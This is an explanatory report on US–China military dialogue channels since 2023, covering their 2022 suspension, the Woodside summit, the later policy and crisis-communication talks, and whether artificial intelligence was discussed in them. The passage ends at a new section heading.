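# US–China defense talks since 2023 and whether they covered artificial intelligence

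## The defense channels, their suspension in 2022 and the Woodside agreement

US and Chinese defense officials and military officers talk through several channels. Ministers meet at conferences, senior commanders speak by phone, policy officials hold annual talks, and naval and air officers review close encounters between their ships and aircraft. China broke off most of these contacts in August 2022. On 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore them, and also agreed that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI).

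The two promises were separate, and the second gave the armed forces no role. Neither government publishes transcripts of the defense talks, so it is hard to establish whether AI has come up in them anyway. Each government releases its own official summary, called a readout, after a meeting, and the two often differ.

### Who meets whom

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) holds the talks with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since September 2025. Most of the talks take place through six channels.

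| Channel | US side | Chinese side | Purpose | Began | Last contact before August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense ministers | Secretary of defense | Minister of national defense | Defense relations, regional security | 1980 visit to Beijing | June 2022, Singapore |
| Military chiefs | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Operational issues | Ad hoc | July 2022, by telephone |
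| Theater commanders | Indo-Pacific commander | Heads of the PLA's theater commands | Operational issues | Ad hoc | None since at least spring 2021 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Deputy assistant secretary of defense | Deputy director, Office for International Military Cooperation | Planning contacts, policy disputes | 2006 | September 2021 |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Indo-Pacific Command and its naval and air forces | PLA naval and air forces | Safety of encounters at sea and in the air | 1998 | December 2021 |
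| Crisis Communications Working Group | Pentagon policy officials | PLA counterparts | Preventing and managing crises | 2020 | None in 2022 |

Most of these entries come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on the PLA. The report also covers a higher policy dialogue, at assistant secretary level, which the PLA postponed indefinitely in 2020, so the system had gaps well before the political break of 2022.

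The policy talks have the widest agenda. They grew out of a dialogue between the two ministries that Chinese state media called a "special policy dialogue", according to AFP's *US-China begin defense ministry security talks* (January 2005). The first round under the present name was held in December 2006. The talks are supposed to take place every year, alternating between Beijing and Washington, according to the Navy Times. A typical round starts with the calendar of planned exchanges and then turns to policy, a US official said in Breaking Defense's *‘Important step’: US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024). The US delegation to the fifteenth round, in Beijing in January 2020, included people from the secretary's office, the Joint Staff, Indo-Pacific Command and the Beijing embassy (U.S. Department of Defense, 2020). If either side wanted to raise a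 new subject such as AI with the other's defense officials, it would fit most easily in these talks.

The maritime agreement is much narrower. Negotiators initialed it in December 1997, and Defense Secretary William Cohen signed it in Beijing the next month. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, the parties agreed only to hold meetings about maritime and air safety and did not settle how to communicate during a crisis.

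The date of its last meeting before the break is slightly uncertain. Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, dates it to December 2021, but the annual report to Congress describes regular meetings from 1998 only "until 2020". Both can be right if the 2021 session fell outside the regular series. The policy talks had also become less frequent. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks*, published when they resumed, records that they had last taken place in September 2021, and last in person in January 2020.

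### Why the two systems fit badly

The officials paired in the table are often not true counterparts. The US secretary of defense stands directly below the president in the chain of command and passes orders to the commanders of US forces. In China, the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, commands the PLA. The Congressional Research Service found that China's defense minister has no operational command of forces and works mainly on foreign contacts, and that China uses the ministry's name and titles for dealing with foreigners. (Its report predates the PLA's 2016 reorganization, which created today's five theater commands but left the Party in command.) When the two ministers meet, the Chinese minister therefore cannot give orders to the PLA but can report the conversation to people who can.

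The counterparts one level down are similarly mismatched. The Pentagon's policy office helps write US defense policy, while its Chinese counterpart, the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation, handles the PLA's relations with other armed forces. A liaison office can pass a message about a new technology to whoever decides on it, but it probably cannot negotiate over that technology on its own authority.

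The US Indo-Pacific commander has no single Chinese counterpart, because several theater commands divide the region among them. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the commander sent call requests to the Southern, Northern and Eastern theater commands in the first half of 2023, and the PLA ignored all three.

The United States and China also disagree about what the talks are for. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes, called their approaches "diametrically opposed". American officials wanted to start with low-level contact and work up through mutual understanding to strategic agreement, while Chinese officials wanted strategic agreement first, with specific activities to follow from it. Chen Zhou, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, argued in 2011 that Western militaries treat transparency as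 the basis for trust, whereas the PLA treats trust as a condition for transparency.

Kurt Campbell, a former senior US diplomat for Asia, argued in 2014 that China deters its adversaries by leaving them unsure, so deterrence works better for Beijing when the two forces understand less about each other's operations. If that is right, a channel meant to reduce uncertainty offers the PLA less than it offers the Pentagon. Washington has its own reasons for caution, and since the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, US law has restricted contacts that would give the PLA "inappropriate exposure" to certain operational areas.

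### The break of August 2022

Both the United States and China had suspended or limited military contacts before 2022. Washington cut contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and limited them again in 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane. The PLA suspended exchanges over US arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. The 2001 collision also showed that phone contact is of little use in a crisis if one side does not answer. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the immediate aftermath, neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor the PLA answered or returned calls from Joseph Prueher, then US ambassador in Beijing and a former Pacific commander.

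The disruption of defense contacts in 2022 began in July, when the PLA cancelled a planned call between the US Indo-Pacific commander and the head of its Southern Theater Command. The disruption is usually blamed on a slightly later event, the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, on 2 and 3 August. Beijing, which claims the island as its territory, had objected strongly to the trip.

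On 5 August 2022 China published eight countermeasures, none of which mentioned AI (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). The first three cancelled the theater commanders' talk, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings. The other five suspended cooperation on illegal immigration, criminal legal assistance, transnational crime, counternarcotics and climate change.

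In the Chinese text, China called off meetings and left the 1998 maritime agreement itself in place, although the English version reads as if it had abolished three institutions. *ITOW* (2022), from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, translates the first item as cancelling a phone call between theater leaders and the second as cancelling a working meeting between the defense departments. The distinction made little practical difference for the next year, since the PLA stayed away from all three. The Pentagon counted the cancelled maritime talks as a violation of the agreement. China Daily reported that Senior Colonel Wu Qian, speaking for China's defense ministry, defended the cancellations as "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" and called the countermeasures a necessary warning.

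The list did not mention contact between ministers or between the military chiefs, and a little of this contact continued. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met China's minister, General Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia in November 2022. In September, China's defense attaché in Washington briefed a Pentagon official on Beijing's Taiwan white paper at the Pentagon's request, and the Pentagon briefed the attaché on two of its own strategy documents. But the PLA refused a call from Austin in August and calls from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in August and December. It also declined to convene the crisis communications group. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported the recurring exchanges it held in 2022 as "None."

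Defense contacts worsened in 2023. On 4 February a US fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, and China declined. By June China had declined two such requests to Wei and ignored approaches about the policy talks, the maritime talks and the crisis group.

In March 2023 General Li Shangfu replaced Wei. Li had been under US sanctions since 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian arms, and Chinese officials cited Washington's refusal to lift them as one cause of a "negative atmosphere" for talks. In early May Austin invited Li to meet at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defense conference in Singapore. China declined days before the conference opened, according to AFP's *China declines meeting with US defense chief* (2023). They shook hands at a dinner there but held no talks.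 Austin told the conference he was "deeply concerned" that China would not engage more seriously on crisis management.

It is hard to judge how much the sanctions mattered. They gave Beijing a grievance specific to Li that Washington could have removed. But the PLA had refused Austin's calls to Wei in August 2022 and February 2023, before Li's appointment, so the sanctions cannot explain the whole freeze. The Pentagon argues that Beijing grants or withholds military contact to reward or punish US behavior. That explanation fits the longer record better, though it comes from one of the two parties.

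Some working contact continued even then. In April 2023, during the fighting in Sudan, the PLA asked for US help evacuating Chinese diplomats from Khartoum, and the Pentagon passed on evacuation routes to the coast. In June, officials from both defense ministries attended an experts' meeting of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states in Cairo.

### More than 180 intercepts

American officials argued for restoring the channels mostly by citing Chinese intercepts of US aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 China Military Power Report* (2023), a fact sheet on the annual report, lists over 180 "coercive and risky" PLA intercepts of US aircraft in the region between the fall of 2021 and the fall of 2023. According to Garamone's *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft*, Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defense for the Indo-Pacific,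 said an intercept counted if the Chinese pilot maneuvered recklessly, released chaff or flares, or approached a US aircraft too fast or too close. Ratner said there were more such intercepts in those two years than in the whole preceding decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300.

The figure therefore leaves out ordinary intercepts, which Admiral John Aquilino, then the Indo-Pacific commander, said happen every day around the world and are mostly safe. It also depends on American judgment of what is too close. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos* (2023) illustrates the range with 15 dated cases. In May 2022, a Chinese fighter came back and flew within 15 feet to the side of a US plane and 10 feet below it. In January 2022, a fighter crossed 100 yards in front of a US aircraft and forced it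 to fly through the fighter's wake. In July 2023, a Chinese pilot released eight flares from 900 feet away.

The Pentagon's count of intercepts starts in the fall of 2021, most of a year before Pelosi's visit, and five of the 15 published cases happened before China cancelled anything. These dates don't support the view that the intercepts resulted from the silence between the two militaries. The cut-off did remove the meetings at which officers could have discussed such incidents. By October 2023, Aquilino had been asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts for two and a half years, and they had not accepted a single request.

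The PLA sees the danger differently. At a maritime safety meeting in 2010, its officers blamed the risk on US reconnaissance flights and ships near China, and said that any further collision would be the United States' fault alone. In the safety talks, the Pentagon focuses on how pilots fly, while the PLA has often focused on whether US forces should be near China at all.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

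The two presidents issued no joint statement at Woodside, as Good Morning America (2023) noted. What they agreed therefore has to be drawn from two separate documents, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The safest reading of the agreement includes only the points that appear in both.

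| Subject | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| High-level military communication | Leaders welcomed its resumption | Leaders agreed to resume it "on the basis of equality and respect" |
| Policy coordination talks and MMCA meetings | Resumption, in the same sentence | Resumption, in the same sentence |
| Theater commanders' calls | Both sides are "resuming" them | Both sides are to "conduct" them |
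| AI | Government talks to address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety | Government talks, among areas for dialogue and cooperation |

The two texts nearly match on the military items, including their order. The small difference over theater commanders may be deliberate, since "resuming" implies an established practice and Aquilino, for example, had no earlier calls to resume. The American version omits the Chinese phrase about equality and respect, which Beijing could later cite to say that Washington has not kept to the terms. Neither government mentioned the crisis communications group. China also had no defense minister that day because Xi had removed Li three weeks earlier, so the highest channel could not have restarted immediately.

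Both readouts list AI separately from the military items. In the American readout, AI has a one-sentence paragraph after the military one. In the Chinese readout, it shares a sentence with a new working group on counternarcotics, and the military items come in the next sentence. Biden also separated the topics when he spoke to reporters that afternoon. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), he lists counternarcotics first, direct military contact second and AI third, promising to "get our experts together" on risk and safety without saying which experts.

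The sentence on AI names no ministry, military or civilian. "Government talks" could include defense officials, and neither text excludes them. But the drafters named two defense channels a line or so away and could have named one for AI. The simplest reading is that they meant AI to have its own track.

The two sides also described the AI talks differently. Only the American text mentions risks and safety. Xi listed AI with climate change among "emerging areas" of common interest, and in the same meeting complained about US export controls and other curbs on Chinese technology. The governments had therefore agreed to discuss AI but had not publicly agreed on the purpose of the talks, which opened in Geneva in May 2024.

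The two countries acted sooner on the military items. General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli of the PLA's Joint Staff Department on 21 December 2023, and the policy talks resumed at the Pentagon in January (Kuramitsu, 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). Diplomats from the two countries had also met on nuclear arms control on 6 November, nine days before the summit, but outside the defense channels. A senior US defense official conceded to the Navy Times that nothing prevented China from cutting off the talks again.

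### The pledge on weapons that did not appear

For a few days before the summit, it looked as if the two countries might take up military uses of AI. The South China Morning Post article *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads.

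Others who followed the preparations doubted that there would be a pledge. Bishop (2023), in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, a newsletter on Chinese politics, would have been "shocked" by one and had heard instead about a possible working group. Beijing also wanted to use the group to complain about technology controls. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* made a similar prediction. Matt Murray, a senior US official for the wider Asia-Pacific summit that week, told reporters not to expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

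The nuclear half of the story was at least plausible. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, thought human control over nuclear weapons was about the easiest thing for the two countries to agree on.

However, American diplomats had recently removed a passage on human control over nuclear weapons from the US government's Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary norms that 45 other countries had joined and China had not. The passage was in the version published in February 2023, but it was keeping some states from signing. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official in charge, explained the removal on 13 November, two days before Biden met Xi.

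A ban on autonomous weapons was even less likely, and might have had little effect. Beijing tends to define such weapons as systems that have no human oversight and cannot be shut off once launched, so a ban in those terms would leave out most of what any military would want to build. Neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit on AI.

In the event, both governments promised talks, but neither readout mentions a ban on any use of AI or connects AI with drones or nuclear warheads. Biden did not connect them at the press conference either. Officials may have discussed a pledge and failed to agree on it, or put it off for the new talks. The newspaper's sources may also have mistaken an American hope for a settled text. The public documents do not show which explanation is right.

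### Grading the evidence

The reported pledge shows why it helps to separate kinds of evidence when asking whether AI came up at a given meeting. Four grades cover the cases, from strongest to weakest:

- Named in both readouts. The promise of government talks on AI at Woodside belongs here.
- Named in one readout. The purpose of those talks, reducing risk and improving safety, appears only in the American text.
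- Reported only by officials or the press. Biden told reporters that either president could now pick up the phone and the other would take the call. Neither readout records that arrangement.
- No public trace. On the strength of the two readouts and Biden's remarks, a discussion of AI in nuclear control at Woodside falls here.

A press report counts toward the third grade only if it describes what happened at the meeting. Even a well-sourced forecast is evidence about the preparations. The grades measure only how well a discussion is documented, so a subject in the lowest grade may still have taken up an hour of the meeting.

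The American and Chinese readouts of the Woodside meeting each omit highly contentious subjects that the other includes, so a subject missing from one readout may still have been discussed. According to the American readout, Biden raised human rights in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, support for Ukraine, and freedom of navigation. None of these appears in the Chinese readout. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Biden to stop arming Taiwan, which the American readout omits. Some channels are also confidential by design. Article 4 of the 1998 maritime agreement keeps the consultations between the parties, though they may share an agreed summary with others.

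If governments don't announce an agreement, they probably haven't reached one, because they usually want credit for what they have agreed, and a commitment about how forces behave does little good if nobody outside the talks knows about it. At Woodside, both governments publicly listed each channel they were resuming.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone raised AI at a meeting, and that a readout would mention it 40 percent of the time if someone did. If the readout doesn't mention AI, the chance that someone raised it falls to about 38 percent. Now suppose there is also a 50 percent chance that the two sides reached an agreement on AI, but that a readout would mention an agreement 95 percent of the time. If the readout doesn't mention one, the chance that they reached an agreement falls to about 5 percent.

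The real rates are unknown and surely vary by channel. A second readout that omits the subject adds some evidence, but less than the first, because both governments may have the same reason to leave it out. The inference also works best for substantive agreements, because two delegations could easily agree to return to a subject next year and neither would bother to announce it.

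## Policy talks and the crisis communications working group

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks were the first regular channel to restart after the Woodside summit, and the one where a new subject could most easily be added. Pentagon and PLA officials have held three rounds since then: at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024, in Beijing on 14 and 15 September 2024, and in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025. The official summaries of these rounds don't mention AI, and neither do those of the latest meeting of the Crisis Communications Working Group, a smaller body that deals with how the two militaries contact each other in an emergency.

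The January 2024 summaries are fairly detailed, so a subject's absence from them is some evidence that it wasn't discussed. Absence from most of the later summaries is weaker evidence, because they are so short that they leave out even Taiwan, which almost certainly came up.

### The two rounds of 2024

Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the US side in both rounds. His counterpart was a deputy director of the Office for International Military Cooperation, Major General Song Yanchao in January and Major General Ye Jiang in September. Officials of about this rank normally lead these talks. Liang (2018), in *U.S., Chinese military officials meet for defense policy coordination talks*, reported that an acting deputy assistant secretary led the US delegation in early 2018. The Washington Times (2024) nevertheless took the relatively low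 rank of the January delegations as a sign that contacts had not returned to their earlier level. That was a fair comment on military contacts as a whole, since the two defense ministers had not yet met.

The table compares the official American and Chinese accounts. For January, the American column comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), and the Chinese column comes from a defense ministry statement reprinted by the Hong Kong news agency CRNTT in *國防部:中美舉行第17次國防部工作會晤* (2024). For September, the American column comes from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), and the Chinese column comes from the ministry's summary, relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024).

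| Subject | January, US | January, China | September, US | September, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense relations | Open lines keep competition from becoming conflict | Ties based on "equality and respect"; US should heed China's concerns | Same point, plus finishing the year's exchanges | Military relations and next contacts |
| Air and sea safety | Operational safety; US will keep flying and sailing where law allows | US should recognize the "root cause" and restrain its forces | Absent | Absent |
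| Taiwan | One China policy unchanged; peace in the Strait | No concessions; stop arming Taiwan | Peace in the Strait | Absent |
| South China Sea | Freedom of navigation; harassment of Philippine vessels | Smaller US presence; no support for a "certain country" | Freedom of navigation; actions against Philippine operations | Absent |
| Russia and Ukraine | Russia's war | Absent | China's support for Russia's defense industry | Absent |
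| North Korea | Recent provocations | Absent | Ongoing provocations | Absent |
| AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

In January each government mostly described what its own delegation had said. The American text is largely a list of points that Chase made, and the Chinese text is largely a list of demands on the United States. Neither records a reply. The absence of AI from both texts is therefore slightly stronger evidence that it was not raised than it would be in a joint summary. If Chase had raised military uses of AI, the Pentagon would have left out its own initiative. If Song had complained about US technology controls, the Chinese ministry would have left out one of its own complaints. Either could have happened, since both texts also contain catch-all phrases such as "regional and global security issues", but both governments seem to have been willing to list their grievances.

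On safety in the air and at sea, the two delegations were still having the argument they had in 2010. Chase talked about operating safely and said that US forces would go on flying and sailing wherever international law allows. The Chinese side wanted the Americans to recognize the "root cause" of the problem, by which it presumably meant the presence of US forces near China, and to discipline their front-line units. (The ministry's English version has "troops on the ground", which is an odd phrase for pilots and sailors.)

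The delegations also had little time. A senior US defense official told the Navy Times that a quarter of the January meetings went to scheduling other talks and the rest to policy. If the two days were equally full, that left about a day and a half for Taiwan, the South China Sea, Ukraine, North Korea, air and sea safety and anything else. The official described the talks as a chance to be "frank and candid" about the relationship and American concerns. A delegation could briefly state a position on AI in that setting but could hardly negotiate one.

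The scheduling was also the main result. The official who spoke to the Navy Times expected the maritime safety talks to resume next, and the working group for those talks met in Honolulu that April. Neither government announced any agreement on policy.

Before the September talks, a senior U.S. defense official lowered expectations, telling reporters that talking to China did not "indicate any change in our approach", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Delegation to Hold Talks With Chinese Counterparts in Beijing* (2024). Chase was in Beijing anyway for the Xiangshan Forum, China's annual defense conference. ABC News' *US-China military leaders hold routine talks to discuss South China Sea tensions* reported that on the day the talks ended, a Philippine ship left Sabina Shoal, a part of the South China Sea that both China and the Philippines claim, after Chinese vessels had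 blocked attempts to resupply the ship.

Clark (2024) reports in *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China* that the US delegation urged China to encourage stability and de-escalation in the Middle East, a subject the September readout omits. The Pentagon can therefore leave a subject out of a readout even when its delegation raised it and its news service reported it, so the table may not include everything the two sides discussed. Neither Clark nor ABC News mentions AI among the subjects.

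The Chinese summary of the September round doesn't show whether the delegations discussed AI. It refers to military relations, "interactions in the next stage" and "issues of common concern", but names none of those issues. Since it doesn't name even Taiwan, it probably would have left out AI whether or not the delegations had discussed it. *China calls on US to stabilize, improve military ties* (Jiang, 2024) reports an equally general call later that month by the ministry's spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, for "candid, effective and constructive" dialogue.

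Both rounds therefore get the lowest evidence grade for AI, "no public trace". The January texts are fairly good evidence that AI was at most a minor subject. The September texts are weaker evidence, because only the American side published any detail. By September the two governments had also held their Geneva talks on AI, so officials who wanted to discuss it had another venue.

The September round produced no announced policy agreement either. Chase welcomed the exchanges held since January and urged both sides to complete the remaining ones before the end of the year. These probably included the crisis communications working group. Semafor reported that Lloyd Austin and China's new defense minister, Admiral Dong Jun, had made plans in May to convene the group by the end of the year.

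### A 19th round, and no sign of a 20th

The talks continued after the 2024 US presidential election, though ABC News had noted that September that they might not, and 15 months passed before the next round. On 31 October 2025 Pete Hegseth, President Donald Trump's defense secretary, met Dong in Malaysia. Hegseth said they had agreed to reboot military links to "deconflict and deescalate", according to AFP's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025). The 19th round followed about six weeks later. Ye again led the Chinese side, and Alvaro Smith held Chase's old post.

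The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) differs greatly from the two 2024 readouts. Smith supported "a wider range of military-to-military communications" to promote strategic stability and keep crises from escalating. He described American interests in the region as "significant, but also scoped and reasonable", and said the Pentagon was ready to defend them. The readout does not mention Taiwan, the South China Sea, Russia, North Korea or any US ally.

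The readout doesn't mention Taiwan, but someone very likely raised it during the two days of talks. The Pentagon had probably stopped publishing its complaints, in keeping with the administration's friendlier tone toward Beijing. The readout is therefore weak evidence about whether the two sides discussed AI, since officials who left out the biggest dispute between the two militaries could easily have left out AI too. "Strategic stability" usually refers to nuclear weapons. It could also cover AI in nuclear command systems, but nothing in the text suggests that it does.

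The American readout appears to be the only widely circulated official summary of the round. The Star's *Senior US and Chinese defence officials meet as ‘military-to-military’ dialogue continues* (2025) attributes its account to the Pentagon. This round's grade is again "no public trace."

There was no public sign of a 20th round by early December 2026, though one seems likely. In a July 2026 speech, *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, Smith referred to "my annual engagements" with Ye and called the military relationship "stronger than it has been in years". If the hosts keep alternating, the next round will be in Beijing.

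In the speech, which marked the anniversary of the PLA's founding, Smith said these contacts reduce misperception, prevent miscalculation and serve as a channel for crisis prevention, and that the Pentagon wants them to last "regardless of broader strategic dynamics". Smith did not mention AI. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, repeated four red lines, which Robson (2026) lists as Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its development rights. Development rights are the closest thing to AI in Robson's account, because Chinese officials often cite them when they object to US technology controls.

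The Pentagon's policy office also has contacts with China above Smith's level, though the ones Smith described are with diplomats rather than members of the PLA such as Ye. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, met Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, at the Pentagon on 23 July and has also met Xie.

### The crisis group and the telephone link

The Crisis Communications Working Group has a narrower job than the policy talks. Its members discuss how officials and officers should reach each other when a crisis starts, and what the two sides can do beforehand to prevent one. They don't manage crises themselves. The group held its first meeting by video in October 2020.

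The two militaries had already set up a defense telephone link, a secure line between the Pentagon and China's defense ministry, under a 2008 agreement. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, which covers new policy and strategy documents and the observation of exercises. A 2015 annex to that memorandum set out how to use the telephone link in a military crisis. The memorandum had a working group, which held its annual meeting during the policy talks of early 2018, according to Liang.

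The Pentagon and the PLA had a phone line, a procedure for using it in an emergency, and a group meant to improve both well before talks broke off in 2022. These helped little because the PLA could still decline to answer a call or convene the group.

China counts the November 2026 meeting as the group's fourth, so the group must have met twice between its first session and that one. One of those meetings was probably the one that Austin and Dong planned in May 2024. The Pentagon now describes the group's meetings as annual.

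### Why calls go unanswered

US officials and analysts say the two countries see military risk differently, with Washington pushing for more and deeper communication and Beijing reluctant to engage, according to The Express Tribune. A commentary in China-US Focus traces the difference to how each country approaches crises. The United States believes it has a right to operate near China as long as it stays within international law, so it expects encounters and wants lines of communication open when they happen. China emphasizes preventing crises and sees the American presence as the source of the tension.

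Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, made the Chinese case bluntly when he told the South China Morning Post that if the Americans don't want accidents, they should stay away or fly near China less often. On this view, a reliable hotline has a drawback for Beijing, because it makes the flights that China wants to stop somewhat safer to continue. Zhou also said that nobody wants a collision and that it was unclear how the two countries would resolve a crisis after one. That is a good argument for a hotline, though China has been more reluctant than the United States to use one.

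This explanation works well for the routine talks about intercepts, but less well for the best-documented refusal of a crisis call. In February 2023 the PLA declined Austin's call about a Chinese balloon over the United States, even though answering it would not have encouraged any American flights near China.

Two other explanations fit that case better. One is the Pentagon's view that Beijing withholds military contact to show displeasure. Beijing had reason to be displeased, because a US fighter had just shot down the balloon.

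The other explanation is that the defense minister lacks command authority. An official who answers the phone in the first hours of a crisis may have to say something before the leadership has settled on a position, so it is safer for that official not to answer. This is an inference from the command structure, and no Chinese official has confirmed it in these cases. But it would also explain the unanswered calls after the 2001 collision.

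The equipment does not seem to be the obstacle, since senior officers on both sides have spoken by video when they arranged it in advance. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs did so in December 2023, and the Indo-Pacific commander did in September 2024. A new agreement would be most useful if it named people on each side who have to answer calls and gave them permission to talk, which would add much more than a second telephone line.

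### The meeting of November 2026

The group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia "Xanthi" Carras, the principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia in the Pentagon's policy office, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the Office for International Military Cooperation. Both rank below the officials who lead the policy talks.

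Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) relays the Pentagon's account. The two sides agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures" to reduce risk. They also discussed additional crisis-management channels and ways to communicate quickly and effectively. The Pentagon said it would keep discussing defense issues with the PLA in the coming months.

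China gave its account on 13 November, when a reporter asked the defense ministry's spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, about the American announcement. Chen said the two sides had discussed how to carry out the two presidents' consensus, strengthen communication, and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). The rest of the answer covered military relations in general, which Chen hoped would contribute to a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability".

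The Pentagon's account is about procedure and refers to crisis management, a term Chen did not use. The group began as the Crisis Communications Working Group, but the Pentagon's account of the November meeting uses the longer name that China prefers, which adds "prevention". This may be only a courtesy, but it could also mean that the Americans have accepted prevention as part of the agenda, and with it some discussion of where US forces operate.

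Neither account mentions AI, so the meeting gets the grade "no public trace". Neither explicitly mentions the memorandum on crisis communication either, although the two militaries had agreed less than six weeks earlier to sign one as soon as possible. The officials in charge of crisis communication very likely discussed it during their two days of meetings. Chen's reference to the presidents' consensus and the Pentagon's "practical communication measures" may both be indirect mentions of it. If both governments could leave out the most obvious item on the agenda, the absence of AI from their accounts is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

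### The unsigned memorandum

The memorandum came out of Xi's state visit to the United States, which ended on 25 September 2026. A few days before the visit, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the two sides were discussing ways to improve their communication channels. The day after the visit ended, Xinhua's news flash *Urgent* (2026) reported that both militaries had promised to sign a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them. They also agreed to continue cooperating on the search for the remains of US soldiers in China. Xinhua cited a release published after the visit but did not say who had issued it.

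The governments have not published a draft, and little about its content is public. Xinhua gave the subject as crisis communication and prevention, which matches the working group's longer name, so the group is the natural place to negotiate the text. The "additional channels" that officials discussed in November may be part of it. The Russian magazine Profile covered the negotiations in mid-November in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* ("The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents"; Церковный, 2026). Profile framed the story as one about direct channels between the two militaries and crisis communication in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait.

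It is also unclear how the new memorandum would relate to the older agreements. The 2015 annex already has a procedure for crisis notification over the telephone link. The memorandum could replace that procedure, extend it to commanders closer to the scene, or mainly restate it with a fresh political endorsement. A restatement would be the easiest to sign and would probably change the least. No public account specifies whether the memorandum commits anyone to respond within a certain time, which is the important detail given the history of unanswered calls.

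Profile's article cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. The two sides were trying to reach agreement before a summit in Shenzhen, where China was hosting Asia-Pacific leaders that month. The report is weak evidence, since it relies on unnamed sources and Profile had it secondhand. If the report is right, it reverses the usual pattern, in which Washington asks for more communication and Beijing delays. It also suggests that not everyone in Washington shared the enthusiasm in Smith's July speech. The report does not identify the factions or what they disagreed about. Some officials may have objected to the terms, or to any new agreement with the PLA.

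As far as the public record shows, the memorandum was still unsigned in early December 2026, ten weeks after the promise to sign it "as soon as possible". On 20 November, China's defense ministry issued a statement on maritime safety talks that had just ended in Shanghai. The statement covered the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and the agenda for 2027, but did not mention the memorandum, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The omission proves little, because the statement concerned a different channel. But a signing would have given both governments something to announce, and neither appeared to have announced one.

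Nothing public suggests that the memorandum covers AI or uncrewed systems. Xinhua's report on the agreement mentions neither, and Profile linked the text to familiar trouble spots and to channels between the two militaries. A channel for AI incidents has come up, but in the two governments' civilian talks on AI. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence that AI is excluded than it would be for a finished document, because negotiators can still add or remove clauses and have a reason to keep quiet while they do.

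Even a memorandum that never mentions drones could help after a drone accident. If a Chinese uncrewed aircraft hit an American ship, US commanders would first want to know whether someone had ordered it. A call that the right Chinese officer answered within minutes might settle that, and the same kind of call would help after a collision between two crewed planes. A duty to tell the other side when an autonomous system has malfunctioned would go further and would need a separate clause. No official or press account describes one.

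## Talks on safety at sea and in the air

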